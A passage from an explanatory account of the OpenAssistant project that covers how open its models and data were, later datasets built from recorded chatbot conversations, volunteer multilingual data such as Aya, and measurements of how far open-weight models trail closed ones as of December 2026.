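### How open the project was

The European Open Source AI Index assesses AI systems on 14 criteria. Its December 2025 version still has an entry for OpenAssistant, based on the eighth Pythia model. The entry links to public copies of the data and parameters for the base model and the assistant, and to the training code, documentation, model descriptions and a peer-reviewed paper. The licence is Apache 2.0.

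The index notes only small shortcomings. It gives the preprint partial credit because the preprint describes the volunteers' data but not how the base model was made. Only some of the datasets have a proper datasheet, and the index found no installable package.

The entry lists only OASST1 as the assistant's training data. Most of OpenAssistant's models were also trained on synthetic datasets, so a reader who relied on the entry could overestimate the volunteers' contribution. But those datasets were also public, and few companies have documented their assistants this thoroughly.

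### Recording conversations instead of writing them

Researchers who want open conversation data can now record people using a real assistant instead of asking volunteers to play one. In *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 128,569 conversations about coding and writing from three such collections: 71,412 from WildChat, 53,137 from LMSYS Chat and 4,020 from ShareChat. WildChat consists of logs from ChatGPT users, and LMSYS Chat comes from visitors to Chatbot Arena. Zhou and colleagues use the versions called WildChat-4.8M and LMSYS-Chat-1M, named for their approximate number of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M, the smaller of the two, has about 70 times as many conversations as OpenAssistant had finished trees.

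Chen and colleagues studied whether people think for themselves while using a chatbot. They found signs of mental effort in 31.9% of users' messages, but users elaborated, tested or revised ideas in only 4.9%. Longer conversations were more likely to contain such a message. OASST1 would have been no use for this study, which depends on what people do with answers they needed. OpenAssistant's volunteers were usually replying to answers that other people had asked for.

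Recording people's chats with language models also has drawbacks. A developer who trains on the models' replies copies another company's assistant and may have to follow that company's terms. People also tell chatbots private things. *ShareChat* (2025) used a large language model to check that it had removed personal information. OpenAssistant mostly avoided this problem by having people write for publication. It could have recorded the users of its own chat service, but its final release didn't include a set of their chats.

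Volunteer writing probably makes most sense for languages in which few people use chatbots. The AI company Cohere backed the best-known later effort, the multilingual Aya dataset. Even with that support, Aya depended on a few people in the smaller languages, as OpenAssistant had, but it found a role that OASST1 might have filled. *Fixing It in Post* breaks down Tülu 3's mixture by source and labels only Aya as multilingual, perhaps because English and Spanish dominate OASST1.

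### Open models in December 2026

The open alternatives to ChatGPT that OpenAssistant wanted now exist and are only months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open model's score on an index of many tests and looking for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. The leading closed model on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

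| Open model | Score | Released | Behind at release | Behind on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 4 November | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 1 December | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, leads the open models overall. Ergo, the best American open model, is about three months further behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer. Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average gap in the first months of 2026 at four months.

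*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download and run, from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Its examples of open weights all come from companies (Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu). Its examples of open source include EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's models and Hugging Face's SmolLM. OpenAssistant's Pythia assistants belong with the open-source group, while its LLaMA versions were only as open as Meta's base model allowed.

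Fully open models have tended to trail those whose training data isn't public, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3. In December 2025, the paper *Olmo 3* described its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model as the best fully open one of its size and as narrowing the gap to Qwen 3.
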